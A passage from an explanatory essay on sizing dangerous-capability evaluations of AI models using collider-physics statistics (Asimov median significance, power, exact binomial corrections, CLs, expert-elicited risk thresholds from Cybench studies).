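| Detect 20% against a 5% baseline | 5% | 20% | 0.1398 | 9.7, so 10 |
| Rule out 10% when the truth is 2% | 10% | 2% | 0.0513 | 26.4, so 27 |
| Rule out 1% when the truth is zero | 1% | 0% | 0.01005 | 134.6, so 135 |

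The counts differ so much because successes and failures provide very different amounts of evidence. To reach *z* = 1.645, the expected data must be 3.87 times as likely under the assumed rate as under the tested rate. In the detection design, two successes in ten trials multiply this ratio by 16, and the eight failures reduce it to 4.05, which is just enough.

For a model that never succeeds, the expected data set is one in which every trial fails. Each failure is 1/0.99, or 1.0101, times as likely from such a model as from one with a 1 percent success rate. These factors multiply, so it takes 135 failures for the likelihood ratio to reach 3.87. At a rate this low, the divergence per trial is almost equal to the rate being tested, so halving that rate roughly doubles the number of trials needed.

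These figures come from a large-sample formula. Exact binomial calculations require more trials in all three cases, and more than twice as many to rule out 1 percent. In the 20-trial example, the exact test had only a 36 percent chance of ruling out a 20 percent success rate when the true rate was 5 percent, although the formula gives an even chance with 15 trials. The formula allows fractional numbers of successes, which can't occur in a real evaluation.

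### How many more trials for a given power?

With ten trials, the median result of the detection design falls at the cutoff, so its power is only about 50 percent. A plan that sounds like "95 percent confidence" would therefore miss a model with a true success rate of 20 percent about half the time.

For any other power, the planner can use the earlier relation between power and median significance. With Z_A for the median significance that the Asimov data set gives, it reads

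power = Φ(Z_A − *z*).

For 80 percent power, Z_A must exceed the cutoff by 0.842, and for 90 percent by 1.282. Calling this margin *z*_β, the planner needs

*n* = (*z* + *z*_β)² / (2 × KL(*p*₁‖*p*₀)).

Higher power requires ((*z* + *z*_β)/*z*)² times as many trials as the median design. With *z* = 1.645, this factor is about 2.3 for 80 percent power, 3.2 for 90 percent and exactly 4 for 95 percent.

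| Purpose | 50% power (median) | 80% power | 90% power | 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect 20% against a 5% baseline | 10 | 23 | 31 | 39 |
| Rule out 10% when the truth is 2% | 27 | 61 | 84 | 106 |

The table omits the 1 percent design because the multipliers don't apply to it. If the true rate is exactly zero, every evaluation produces zero successes, so the results don't vary around the median. The power is zero until *n* is large enough for zero successes to rule out a 1 percent rate, and 100 percent from then on. A planner who wants to allow for an occasional success has to assume a small positive rate instead.

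### Why physicists accept the median and evaluators should not

Physicists often use the median significance to compare designs rather than to guarantee a result. Canonero and Cowan recommend their formula for choosing cuts, the rules for which collision events to keep. The power level hardly matters for that purpose because, in the large-sample approximation, the design with the highest median significance also has the highest power at any cutoff.

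The median is also less misleading at the threshold for discovery. With *z* = 5, a search needs only 37 percent more data to go from 50 to 80 percent power, and 58 percent more to reach 90 percent. With *z* = 1.645, the same increases in power require 130 and 220 percent more data. An evaluator who uses the median convention with the looser cutoff therefore plans an evaluation that is much further from having adequate power.

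Physicists do not agree on how to condense many simulated experiments into one figure, as *Criteria for projected discovery and exclusion sensitivities of counting experiments* points out. *Mu2e Run I Sensitivity Projections* (2022), from an experiment that looks for muons turning into electrons, defines the "median discovery potential" as the weakest signal with at least a 50 percent chance of meeting the discovery criterion. The collaboration considers that definition clear but not necessarily the best guide to designing the search, so it optimises the event selection with an average over possible outcomes and then quotes the median.

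Punzi makes a more fundamental objection in *Sensitivity of searches for new signals and its optimization*: the significance at the expected count is a poor guide to the chance of observing a signal. His stricter definition of sensitivity builds in a high power and also requires no guess about the signal's strength. This appeals to physicists looking for particles with unknown production rates, and *Punzi-loss* (2021) describes the resulting measure as widely used.

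When confidence and power are both set at 95 percent, Punzi's criterion gives the fourfold multiplier, or 39 trials for the detection design. The earlier exact calculation with 40 trials comes close to the conclusive result his criterion guarantees, since only one possible count excluded neither rate.

An evaluator has stronger reasons than a physicist to want this margin, because if an evaluation misses a dangerous capability, the model may be in public use before anyone tests it again. When a physics search misses a particle, the main consequence is delay, since a later search can still find it.

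As the 20-trial example showed, low power makes a detection test more likely to miss dangerous models, but not a rule-out test. An evaluator who treats a lack of detection as reassuring should therefore plan for 90 or 95 percent power. In a rule-out test, the cutoff provides the protection. Tightening the false positive rate from 5 to 1 percent raises *z* to 2.326, which doubles the number of trials needed at the median and increases it by about 62 percent at 80 percent power. An evaluator should decide which test the release decision depends on before adding trials to raise power.

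### Power formulas already in use for language models

Language-model researchers already had a way to plan sample sizes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two models, A and B, on the same questions:

*n* = (*z*_α/2 + *z*_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/*K*_A + σ_B²/*K*_B) / δ².

Here δ is the smallest difference in average score that the evaluator wants to detect. The term ω² measures how much the gap between the models varies from question to question. The terms σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each model's score varies between attempts at one question, and *K*_A and *K*_B are the numbers of attempts. The test is two-sided because either model could be better, so *z*_α/2 is 1.96 for a 5 percent false positive rate. Miller suggests estimating the variances from earlier evaluation data.

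In Miller's example, ω² is 1/9 and the scores do not vary between attempts. Detecting a difference of three percentage points with 80 percent power then takes 969 questions. Evaluators with a fixed set of questions can instead solve the formula for the smallest difference they could detect. With 198 questions and variances he chose for illustration, raising the attempts per question from one to ten lowers that difference from about 13 percentage points to less than 8.

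The pass-or-fail formula can also be solved for the smallest success rate that a given number of trials can detect. With 50 trials, a 5 percent baseline and 80 percent power, that rate is about 14 percent.

Power analysis has since become easier to do. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides a software library that calculates how many items are needed to detect a given gap between two models, with 80 percent power as the usual target. It can also run simulations for cases where the same items are difficult for both models. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a long practical guide, opens with a chapter on variation between runs, statistical power and paired comparisons.

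Some recent studies of language models plan their samples this way. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that distinguishing a 50 percent rate from a 57 percent rate with 80 percent power takes 796 observations per condition. The study treats this number as an approximate benchmark because the calculation assumes independent observations, whereas the study repeats measurements. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) comes closer to the physicists' method by calculating power as Φ(δ/SE − *z*), where SE is the standard error of the measured difference. The Asimov version has the same form, with √(2*n* × KL) in place of δ/SE.

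For large samples and moderate rates, the two approaches agree. Suppose an evaluator wants to tell a 57 percent rate from a known rate of 50 percent, using the same two-sided test and 80 percent power. The Asimov formula gives 400 trials, and a one-model version of Miller's formula gives 401. (This is about half the 796 in the sycophancy study, where both rates are unknown and each condition needs its own sample.)

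For a single model scored pass or fail, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). When the rates are close to zero, the answer depends heavily on whether the planner uses the tested rate or the assumed true rate for *p*. The following table applies both choices to the three median designs.

| Purpose | Normal formula, variance at tested rate | Normal formula, variance at assumed true rate | Asimov formula |
|---|---|---|---|
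| Detect 20% against a 5% baseline | 6 | 20 | 10 |
| Rule out 10% when the truth is 2% | 39 | 9 | 27 |
| Rule out 1% when the truth is zero | 268 | 0 | 135 |

A planner who estimated the variance from a model that had never succeeded would conclude that no trials were necessary. The Asimov formula avoids this error because it compares the likelihoods at the two rates and does not rely on the variance at either one. But it is not always the most accurate choice. For ruling out a 1 percent success rate, it gives 135 trials, while using the variance at 1 percent gives 268, which is closer to the exact requirement.

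Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that error bars based on the normal approximation suit benchmarks with thousands of examples but become unreliable below a few hundred. All three median designs are smaller than that. The criticism also applies to the Asimov formula, because it relies on the theorems of Wilks and Wald, which are also large-sample results.

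### Unequal tasks

The main advantage of the Asimov approach is that a single likelihood can include tasks that vary in difficulty, as well as quantities that the evaluator does not know exactly. If the tasks were all alike and the baseline were known, an evaluator would gain little from it.

Tasks correspond to the channels of a collider search. Give task *i* its own baseline rate, *p*₀ᵢ, and its own rate for a dangerous model, *p*₁ᵢ. A shared strength parameter μ moves every task from its baseline (μ = 0) to its dangerous rate (μ = 1). The likelihoods multiply, as they do for channels, so the contributions add:

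median Z = √(2 × Σ *n*ᵢ × KL(*p*₁ᵢ‖*p*₀ᵢ)),

where *n*ᵢ is the number of trials on task *i*.

Suppose an evaluation has 20 tasks, with one trial on each. On ten easy tasks, a harmless model succeeds 50 percent of the time and a dangerous one 60 percent. On ten hard tasks, the rates are 1 percent and 20 percent. With these separate rates, the formula gives a median significance of 3.00. If the evaluator instead treats all 20 tasks as interchangeable, the average success rate is 25.5 percent for the harmless model and 40 percent for the dangerous one, and the median significance is only 1.42, below the cutoff. One trial on a hard task provides about 21 times as much evidence as one on an easy task, a difference that is lost when the tasks are pooled. A planner with money for a few more trials would do better to spend it on the hard tasks.

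Planning is simpler than analysing the results. According to Cowan and colleagues, a planner can evaluate each channel separately because the Asimov data give the same best-fitting strength in all of them. Real data will give different strengths, so the evaluator must fit one value of μ to all the tasks together. *Sensitivity optimization of multichannel searches for new signals* (Punzi, 2020) extends Punzi's criterion to several channels, for planners who prefer a guaranteed power to a median significance.

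Miller handles unequal tasks differently, by treating the questions as a random sample from a much larger population. This supports conclusions about questions that nobody has written yet, whereas a likelihood with a fixed rate for each task supports conclusions only about those tasks. In one of Miller's examples, where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to certain, a second attempt at every question reduces the variance of the average score by a third, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. A hundred attempts at ten tasks are therefore not equivalent to one attempt at each of a hundred tasks if the evaluator wants to generalise. To generalise in the Asimov framework, the planner would have to add the variation between tasks to the likelihood.

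### An uncertain baseline

The harmless rate has been a known number so far, but an evaluator might have to measure it, for example by running an older model on the same tasks. The rate then becomes a nuisance parameter, and the older model's trials correspond to the physicists' control sample.

With *n* trials of the new model and *m* of the older one, the best fit under the harmless hypothesis gives both models the same rate, *p̄* = (*np*₁ + *mp*₀)/(*n* + *m*). The median significance is

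median Z = √(2[*n* × KL(*p*₁‖*p̄*) + *m* × KL(*p*₀‖*p̄*)]).

For a 20 percent rate against a 5 percent baseline, the median now reaches 1.645 with 25 trials of each model, compared with 10 trials of the new model when the baseline is known. With ten times as many baseline trials as new ones, 12 trials of the new model are enough, but the older model needs 120. This raises the total from 50 trials to 132, which is inefficient for a single evaluation but could be worthwhile for a developer who will compare many new models with the same baseline.

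The ordinary formula for comparing two proportions also gives 25 trials of each model, so the Asimov calculation only confirms that number in this simple case. But it also lets the evaluator combine the measured baseline with the task-by-task likelihood and calculate the sensitivity of the whole design at once. Each additional unknown needs data or an outside constraint to limit it, as the background does in a collider search.

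## Where would the assumed success rates come from before a model is tested?

The formula for the number of trials takes two success rates as inputs, and the examples so far have used invented ones. Physicists can calculate or measure most of their inputs, but no theory predicts how often an untested AI model will break into a browser, so an evaluator has to rely on less reliable estimates.

### How physicists obtain their rates

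Theory gives the signal rate as a cross-section, measured in femtobarns. A process with a cross-section of one femtobarn happens once, on average, in each inverse femtobarn of collision data. *Observation of a New Particle in the Search for the Standard Model Higgs Boson* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2012), which announced the discovery of the Higgs boson, lists the inputs to its calculation of the expected signal. At the 2012 collision energy, theory predicted a cross-section of 50 femtobarns for Higgs bosons that decay into two photons. ATLAS had 5.9 inverse femtobarns of data at that energy, so it could expect 50 × 5.9 = 295 of these decays. In simulations of the detector, about 40 percent passed the selection, which leaves roughly 118. ATLAS's more detailed calculation gave 110.5. The largest uncertainties in the predicted production rate were about 8 percent each.

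Physicists don't take the simulated detector on trust either. ATLAS corrected it with measurements of familiar particles, such as the Z boson.

Physicists rely more on data to estimate the background. The 110 expected signal events were among 35,251 photon pairs. ATLAS estimated the background by fitting a smooth curve to the masses of these pairs, and a new particle would appear as a bump above the curve. Decays into two W bosons produce no narrow bump, so physicists use control samples, called control regions. *Prospect for the Higgs searches with the ATLAS detector* (Richter-Was, 2009) gives planned figures for one such search. The main region would contain about 29 femtobarns each of signal and W-pair background, and the control region would contain 1.5 of signal and 61 of background. When ATLAS counted the events in such a region in 2012, it had to raise its simulated W-pair background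 by 6 percent in the largest category of events.

These inputs are enough to calculate a sensitivity. For the two-photon search, Richter-Was lists signal cross-sections totaling about 25 femtobarns after selection and background cross-sections totaling 947. Ten inverse femtobarns of data would yield about 254 signal events and 9,470 background events. For these counts, the Asimov formula for a known background gives a median significance of 2.6, the figure that Richter-Was reports.

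### A projection from 2009 and the result in 2012

That projection assumed a Higgs mass of 120 GeV and collisions at 14 teraelectronvolts (TeV), the collider's design energy. Adding searches for photon pairs accompanied by jets (sprays of other particles) raised the projected significance to 3.3. *Standard Model H → γγ discovery potential with ATLAS* (Fang, 2009) also gives 3.3 for a mass of 120 GeV, and gives 3.5 for 130 GeV. The Higgs's actual mass lies between these two, so the projection for it falls between 3.3 and 3.5.

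The collider then ran at 7 TeV in 2011 and 8 TeV in 2012. Collisions at lower energy produce fewer Higgs bosons, so physicists had to redo their projections. Berger, Cao and colleagues (*Higgs Boson Search Sensitivity in the H → WW Dilepton Decay Mode*, 2010) calculated that an ATLAS search for a 160 GeV Higgs boson would need 3 inverse femtobarns of data at 10 TeV to reach a significance of 5, but 8 inverse femtobarns at 7 TeV. CMS, the collider's other large general-purpose experiment, also updated its forecasts for 7 TeV, using the detector's measured performance (*First results from the 2010 pp Run*, 2011).

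By the summer of 2012, ATLAS had nearly 11 inverse femtobarns, close to the 10 that the earlier studies had assumed. It published the expected significance next to the observed one:

| Decay of the Higgs boson | Expected Z | Observed Z |
|---|---|---|
| Two photons | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Four leptons | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Two W bosons | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| All channels combined | 4.9 | 6.0 |

For two photons, the forecast fell from about 3.4 in 2009 to 2.5 in 2012, mainly because of the lower energy, though better analysis made up for some of the loss. The assumed background had also changed. Richter-Was expected 39 percent of it to come from jets mistaken for photons, while ATLAS measured about 25 percent in its 2012 sample, after changing the selection.

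The difference between the expected and observed values in 2012 is mostly due to chance. Observed significances usually vary by about 1 around the median, so the combined result, 1.1 above it, is unremarkable. The two-photon result, 2.0 above, is more unusual. ATLAS also quoted each significance at the mass where the excess was largest, which favours high values. The CMS result, by contrast, was about one standard deviation below expectation, according to the review *The Higgs Boson in the Standard Model* (2012).

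The projections held up well only because physicists could recalculate them when the energy changed. An evaluator faces a comparable change with every new model but has no theory for recalculating the assumed success rates.

### Earlier models, human performance and policy

An earlier model's result is the easiest substitute to obtain. If a released model succeeds in 5 percent of trials and has caused no serious harm, 5 percent is a defensible baseline for a harmless model. But the earlier evaluation may have been small. If the 5 percent came from one success in 20 trials, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.1 to 25 percent.

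Earlier results are less useful for forecasting the next model's performance. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes two sets of results from 2024 on Cybench, a collection of 40 hacking exercises. In one, no model could solve an exercise that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. In the other, the UK's AI Security Institute tested some of the same models with its own supporting software, and every model reliably solved at least 11 of the 14 exercises that had taken people up to 32 minutes. A trend line through such results would mix improvements in the models with improvements in the setup.

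Human performance can help an evaluator choose and rank tasks. The fastest team's time on a Cybench exercise is a good guide to how difficult the exercise will be for language models. But that time is the best among many teams, and an evaluator can't tell from it what fraction of people would succeed. Some experts who worked with Murray and colleagues also pointed out that an exercise can take a long time because it is tedious, not because it requires skill. To get a success rate, an evaluator would have to give the tasks to people under the same rules as the model. The success rate of novices with ordinary tools could then serve as the harmless rate, and that of competent professionals as the dangerous rate. Because testing people is expensive, these rates would come from small samples.

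The remaining option is for a developer or regulator to decide which rate is dangerous. One way is to start from how many attempts an attacker would get. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *m* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*.

Suppose a regulator decides that an attacker must not have a 50 percent chance of success. If attackers get ten attempts, the dangerous rate is 6.7 percent per attempt. If they get 100, it is 0.7 percent. For a model that never succeeds, the formula gives 20 trials to rule out the first rate and 196 for the second, though exact calculations require more than twice as many. Choosing the number of attempts requires a judgment about attackers, not the model. This number matters most for tasks like hacking, where attackers often lose little by failing and can easily recognise a success.

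### Working backwards from harm

A more ambitious approach is to derive the dangerous rate from the harm it would cause. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), published by the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI, gives a method for connecting the two. The method breaks a scenario such as a ransomware attack into four quantities: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. These are first estimated for a world without AI, using historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports.

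They then ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI model of a given ability. Each expert sees a benchmark task and assumes that it is the hardest one the model can solve. The expert gives an estimate with a range, discusses it with the others, and revises it. Repeating this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty produces a curve relating benchmark performance to each quantity, and a simulation combines the curves into an expected annual loss. A regulator could also start from a tolerable loss and find the hardest task a model may solve before the estimate exceeds it.

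This yields a task but not a success rate. The method defines "can solve" as succeeding more than nine times out of ten, but the dangerous rate may be much lower. A model that succeeds 20 percent of the time has an 89 percent chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, which makes it nearly as useful to a patient attacker as a model that succeeds 90 percent of the time. In their earlier Cybench study, Murray and colleagues report that experts asked whether the model was supposed to solve the task once or consistently, and whether it got several tries. An evaluator needs to answer both questions before choosing a rate.

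That study was a pilot, and it shows how far experts can disagree. It covered a single step, in which a criminal group develops malware and gets it running inside a large company. The experts started from a 25 percent chance of success without AI, which professional forecasters had supplied. Seven people completed the two-hour workshop in two separate groups, but the researchers excluded two for misunderstanding the question. The other five gave final estimates between 25.5 and 28 percent for the easiest exercise. For the hardest, which had taken the fastest human team five and a half hours, they gave 38, 38, 70, 70 and 75 percent.

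The two lowest figures came from one group and the three highest from the other. The more worried group argued that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that could solve such difficult problems would help them a great deal. The other group argued that hacking exercises are tidy and isolated, whereas real malware development involves many connected problems. Because the members of each group had talked to one another before giving their final answers, the five estimates are closer to two independent opinions than to five.

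Suppose a policy treated a 50 percent chance of success at this step as intolerable. Every member of the worried group estimated that a model would pass that threshold once it could solve an exercise that took people about four hours. Neither member of the other group thought that solving any of the exercises would put a model past it. More trials can't settle the disagreement, because it is about what solving an exercise would show about a model's chance of success at this step.

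A larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), found similar problems. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI in one of nine attack scenarios. Their disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. They also disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about probabilities, which cannot go above 100 percent. For the other scenarios, the researchers used language models prompted to act as experts. In the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts predicted less total risk than the human ones and expressed less uncertainty, especially about the most capable AI, but this is not evidence that they were more accurate.

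The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet. For now, the models are more useful for choosing which tasks to test and finding out where experts disagree than for estimating what success rate would be dangerous.

### The cost of a wrong guess

These sources are very rough, which matters because the number of trials depends heavily on the assumed rate. The next table shows how many trials the formula requires to detect various true rates against a 5 percent baseline, at 95 percent confidence.

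| True success rate | Trials for 50% power | Trials for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5 | 10 |
| 20% | 10 | 23 |
| 15% | 20 | 45 |
| 10% | 66 | 150 |

If the planner assumes a success rate of 20 percent and the true rate is 10 percent, the evaluation needs 66 trials instead of 10 for the median result to reach the cutoff. When two rates are close together, the number of trials needed to distinguish them grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between them. Here the gap between the model's rate and the 5 percent comparison rate shrinks from 15 percentage points to 5, and the number of trials rises nearly sevenfold.

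Physicists seldom make errors of this size in the signal rate, because their theory is accurate to within perhaps 10 or 15 percent. In the Cybench pilot, experts' estimates of a single probability differed by a factor of two.

Assuming too low a success rate wastes some trials, while assuming too high a rate may cause the evaluation to miss the capability. For example, a planner who assumes a 20 percent success rate and runs 23 trials expects 80 percent power, but if the true rate is 10 percent, the power is only about 25 percent. The results would not reveal the mistake, because one or two successes in 23 trials would look much like the harmless baseline.

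A wrong guess does less damage in a rule-out test. Suppose an evaluator assumes a true success rate of 2 percent and plans 61 trials to have at least 80 percent power to rule out a rate of 10 percent. If the true rate is 5 percent, the power is only about 41 percent, and the evaluator will probably fail to clear a model whose rate is below the 10 percent limit. But the chance of clearing a model with a 10 percent rate is still at most 5 percent.

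### Planning from a threshold instead of a forecast

An evaluator can avoid most of this guesswork by basing the number of trials on which success rates would be dangerous or harmless, rather than on a prediction of the model's own rate. Suppose a developer decides that a 20 percent success rate would be dangerous and 5 percent harmless. The detection test needs enough trials to detect a model that succeeds 20 percent of the time, and the rule-out test needs enough to rule out danger in a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time. With 95 percent confidence and 95 percent power, the formula gives 39 trials for detection and 58 for the rule-out, so 58 trials are enough for both.

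The plan still works if the model's true success rate differs from the assumed rates. A model above 20 percent is easier to detect than the plan assumes, and one below 5 percent is easier to clear. If the true rate is 10 percent, the evaluation may well fail to flag the model, but the developer had already set the dangerous rate at 20 percent. A developer who finds that unacceptable would need to set the dangerous rate at 10 percent before testing and plan for more trials.

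Other industries set limits this way. Murray and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator, which requires that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. The regulator could choose that limit without forecasting the reliability of any particular aircraft.

Somebody still has to choose the rates, and they could abuse that choice. A developer could cut the detection test from 150 trials to 10 by raising the dangerous rate from 10 to 30 percent, without changing the stated confidence or power. The developer should therefore justify the rate by the harm it would allow, before estimating the cost of the evaluation. The evaluator can publish the planned test's power at several rates when experts disagree as much as they did in the Cybench pilot, much as ATLAS published its sensitivity for a range of possible Higgs masses. Anyone who thinks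 10 percent is dangerous could then see that a test sized for 30 percent is too small.

A forecast is still useful for planning. If the developer expects the model's success rate to fall between the harmless and dangerous rates, the evaluation may end without a clear answer, so it would be sensible to set aside time for more trials.

### When the tasks are too easy to show the danger

A threshold is also of little use if the evaluation has few tasks at that level of difficulty. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, study this with a mathematical model that places all dangerous capabilities on a single scale. Each level *y* on the scale has a test sensitivity, *r*(*y*), which measures how readily the available tests reveal that an AI system has reached that level. If the danger threshold is *y** and the system's true level is *y*ₜ, the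 probability that the tests miss the crossing is

exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y** to *y*ₜ.

Only tests between the threshold and the system's true level reduce the chance of a miss, which falls exponentially as the total sensitivity of those tests grows.

In one of their examples, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. A constant sensitivity of 0.5 reproduces their result that a system at the top of the scale goes undetected just under 10 percent of the time. For the same system, the chance of a miss rises to about 40 percent if the sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6 because nobody has built good tests for the higher levels. If the threshold also moves above level 6, the chance exceeds 80 percent.

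If a single success counts as detection, the chance that *n* trials with success rate *p* all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to exp(−*np*) when *p* is small. The sensitivity is then roughly *np*, the expected number of successes at each level of the scale. A sensitivity of 0.5 could mean five trials per level for a system that succeeds 10 percent of the time.

Bova and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration, assume that tests never raise false alarms, and acknowledge that measuring the real sensitivity curve would be difficult. An evaluator therefore can't take success rates from their model, but the model gives a reason to build enough tasks at the dangerous level before choosing a number of trials.

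## How far off is the formula when successes are few?

The three median designs call for 10, 27 and 135 trials, and each would produce two successes or fewer on average. The formula behind those trial counts comes from theorems about large samples, so we have good reason to doubt it here. With a single success rate, an evaluator can check the formula against the binomial distribution, which gives exact probabilities at any sample size. The exact figures below use this distribution at the same 95 percent confidence.

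### The conditions behind Wilks's theorem

*Searching for new physics with profile likelihoods* (Algeri, Aalbers and colleagues, 2019) lists five conditions for Wilks's theorem. There must be enough data. The true parameter values must lie inside their allowed range, away from its edges. Different parameter values must predict different data (identifiability). The tested hypothesis must be a special case of a wider model, and that wider model must be true for some value of its parameters.

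A success rate near zero violates the first two conditions. Having enough data depends more on the expected number of successes than on the number of trials. A model with a 1 percent success rate succeeds 1.35 times on average in 135 trials and almost never more than four times. The theorem treats the best-fitting rate as normally distributed, but a normal distribution is a poor approximation for a quantity with only five likely values. In 26 percent of such evaluations every trial fails, so the best-fitting rate is zero, the lowest possible value.

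The second condition fails completely when the planner assumes a model that never succeeds. The true rate is then zero, at the edge of its range, and the best fit is zero in every repetition, so the estimates do not scatter. Chernoff's half chi-square does not help because it applies when the tested value is at the edge, and the tested rate here, 1 percent, is inside the range.

Simulation is the usual alternative, but Algeri and colleagues warn that it can also mislead when the true value of a nuisance parameter lies at the edge of its allowed range. If an evaluator measures the harmless baseline with an older model that fails every trial, the fitted baseline is zero. Simulations that use this value will never produce a harmless success, so a single success by the new model would look like proof of danger.

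Identifiability can also fail if an evaluator adds a parameter for the kind of task that a dangerous model is good at, because this parameter has no effect on the data when the model is harmless. In practice the evaluator would test each kind of task and notice the strongest result, which raises the chance of a false alarm. Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect. With ten independent tests and a 5 percent cutoff for each, a harmless model could have a 40 percent chance of triggering at least one.

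### What a clean sheet can rule out

A clean sheet is an evaluation in which every trial fails. No result has fewer successes, so the exact p-value for a tested rate *p*₀ is simply the probability of *n* failures in a row, (1 − *p*₀)^*n*. Ruling out *p*₀ at 95 percent confidence therefore requires

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*₀).

For a 1 percent rate this gives 298.1, so the evaluator needs 299 trials without a success. The formula gave 135. After 135 failures the p-value is 0.257, or about 74 percent confidence. A model that succeeds 1 percent of the time would pass a 135-trial evaluation about one time in four.

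Since −ln(0.05) is 2.996, a small rate *p*₀ requires about 3/*p*₀ trials, and *n* clean trials rule out rates above roughly 3/*n*. The exact limit is 2.2 percent after 135 clean trials and 13.9 percent after 20.

The error comes from how the formula converts a likelihood ratio into a p-value. It gives 135 trials because a result of zero successes is then about 3.87 times as likely from a model that never succeeds as from one with a 1 percent success rate. The first model is certain to produce that result, so the second must produce it with a probability of about 1/3.87, or 26 percent, which is the exact p-value. Wilks's theorem converts the same ratio to 5 percent because it assumes a smooth distribution with a thin tail, whereas here about a quarter of the probability falls on a single result.

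The size of the error does not depend on the tested rate, *p*₀. *Criteria for projected discovery and exclusion sensitivities of counting experiments* works through the equivalent case of a collider search with no background. The large-sample formula for exclusion then reduces to Z = √(2*s*), where *s* is the expected number of signal events. Setting Z to 1.645 gives *s* = 1.353. The true probability of seeing no events is e^(−*s*), which falls to 0.05 only when *s* reaches 2.996, so the formula underestimates the data needed by a factor of 2.2. An evaluation follows the same equations, with −*n* ln(1 − *p*₀) in place of *s*.

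The factor does depend on the confidence level. For a false positive rate of α with cutoff *z*, it is 2 ln(1/α)/*z*².

| Required confidence | *s* from the formula | *s* from the exact calculation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.82 | 2.30 | 2.8 |
| 95% | 1.35 | 3.00 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 2.71 | 4.61 | 1.7 |
| Z = 5 | 12.5 | 15.1 | 1.2 |

The error would be only 20 percent at the physicists' threshold for discovery. An evaluator who uses the formula with a 95 percent cutoff gets a much worse approximation.

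### When a harmless model sometimes succeeds

The same figure of 2.996 also applies to searches with a background. *Statistical significances and projections for proton decay experiments* (Bhattiprolu, Martin and Wells, 2022) shows that the CLs criterion never excludes a signal of fewer than 2.996 expected events at 95 percent confidence, whatever the background or the count. The paper compares two searches that each expect 10.6 events in total and observe five. The first expects 8.4 events from the signal and 2.2 from the background, and the second expects the reverse. The ordinary p-value is 0.0475 for both, which would exclude the signal in each case. CLs is 0.049 for the first search and 0.30 for the second, where a count of five mostly means that the background was low by chance.

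An evaluator who uses CLs needs more trials without a success if a harmless model would sometimes succeed. When none of the *n* trials succeeds, the binomial version of CLs is ((1 − dangerous rate)/(1 − harmless rate))^*n*. If the harmless rate is 2 percent, ruling out a dangerous rate of 10 percent takes 36 trials without a success, compared with 29 under the ordinary test.

A detection test has the opposite problem if the evaluator assumes the harmless rate is exactly zero. One success would then refute the harmless hypothesis, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite and the formula gives zero as the required number of trials. But the evaluator still has to observe a success. For this case, Bhattiprolu and colleagues suggest also requiring a minimum probability of seeing at least one event. If that minimum is 95 percent, the search again needs 2.996 expected events. For a model with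 a 1 percent success rate, this means 299 trials, the same number as for the rule-out test.

### The two designs with nonzero rates

With ten trials and a 5 percent baseline, two successes give a p-value of 0.086, so detection requires at least three. A model with a 20 percent success rate gets three or more only 32 percent of the time, well below the 50 percent that the formula predicts. Its median result is two successes, which has an exact significance of 1.36, compared with 1.67 from the formula.

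The second design, with the 27 trials the formula recommends, cannot rule out a 10 percent success rate for any model. A model with that rate fails all 27 trials 5.8 percent of the time, so even zero successes leave the p-value above 0.05. Ruling out 10 percent takes at least 29 trials.

With 29 trials, a model with a true success rate of 2 percent has a 56 percent chance of recording no successes, so the two extra trials raise the power from zero to 56 percent. The power jumps because successes, like events in collider searches, are counted in whole numbers.

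### How extra trials can lower the power

The next table follows the test that rules out a 10 percent rate when the true rate is 2 percent.

| Trials | Most successes that still rule out 10% | False positive rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | None possible | 0% | 0% |
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 56% |
| 45 | 0 | 0.9% | 40% |
| 46 | 1 | 4.8% | 77% |
| 60 | 1 | 1.4% | 66% |
| 61 | 2 | 4.9% | 88% |

From 29 to 45 trials, the evaluator can rule out the dangerous rate only if the model never succeeds. Each added trial gives a harmless model another chance to succeed by luck, so the power falls from 56 to 40 percent. At 46 trials the test allows one success, and the power rises to 77 percent. A graph of power against the number of trials has a sawtooth shape.

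The median significance behaves the same way. With 34 trials, the median result is zero successes, with a significance of 1.91. With 35, the median result is one success, and the significance drops to 1.16. Under the large-sample formula, it rises slightly, from 1.87 to 1.89.

Teeth like these can make a collider search look less sensitive after it takes more data. *Criteria for projected discovery and exclusion sensitivities of counting experiments* shows that a search can also look more sensitive after its background increases. Any sufficiently large set of simulated experiments reproduces the teeth exactly, so they are not noise from running too few simulations. They are more pronounced for exclusion than for discovery because exclusion involves smaller counts. Replacing the median with the probability of passing the cutoff does not remove them.

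The power of a detection test also follows a sawtooth as trials are added. Against a 5 percent baseline, seven trials give 42 percent power to detect a 20 percent rate, because two successes are enough to reject the baseline. With eight trials the test needs three successes, and the power falls to 20 percent. The formula recommends ten trials, which give less power than seven.

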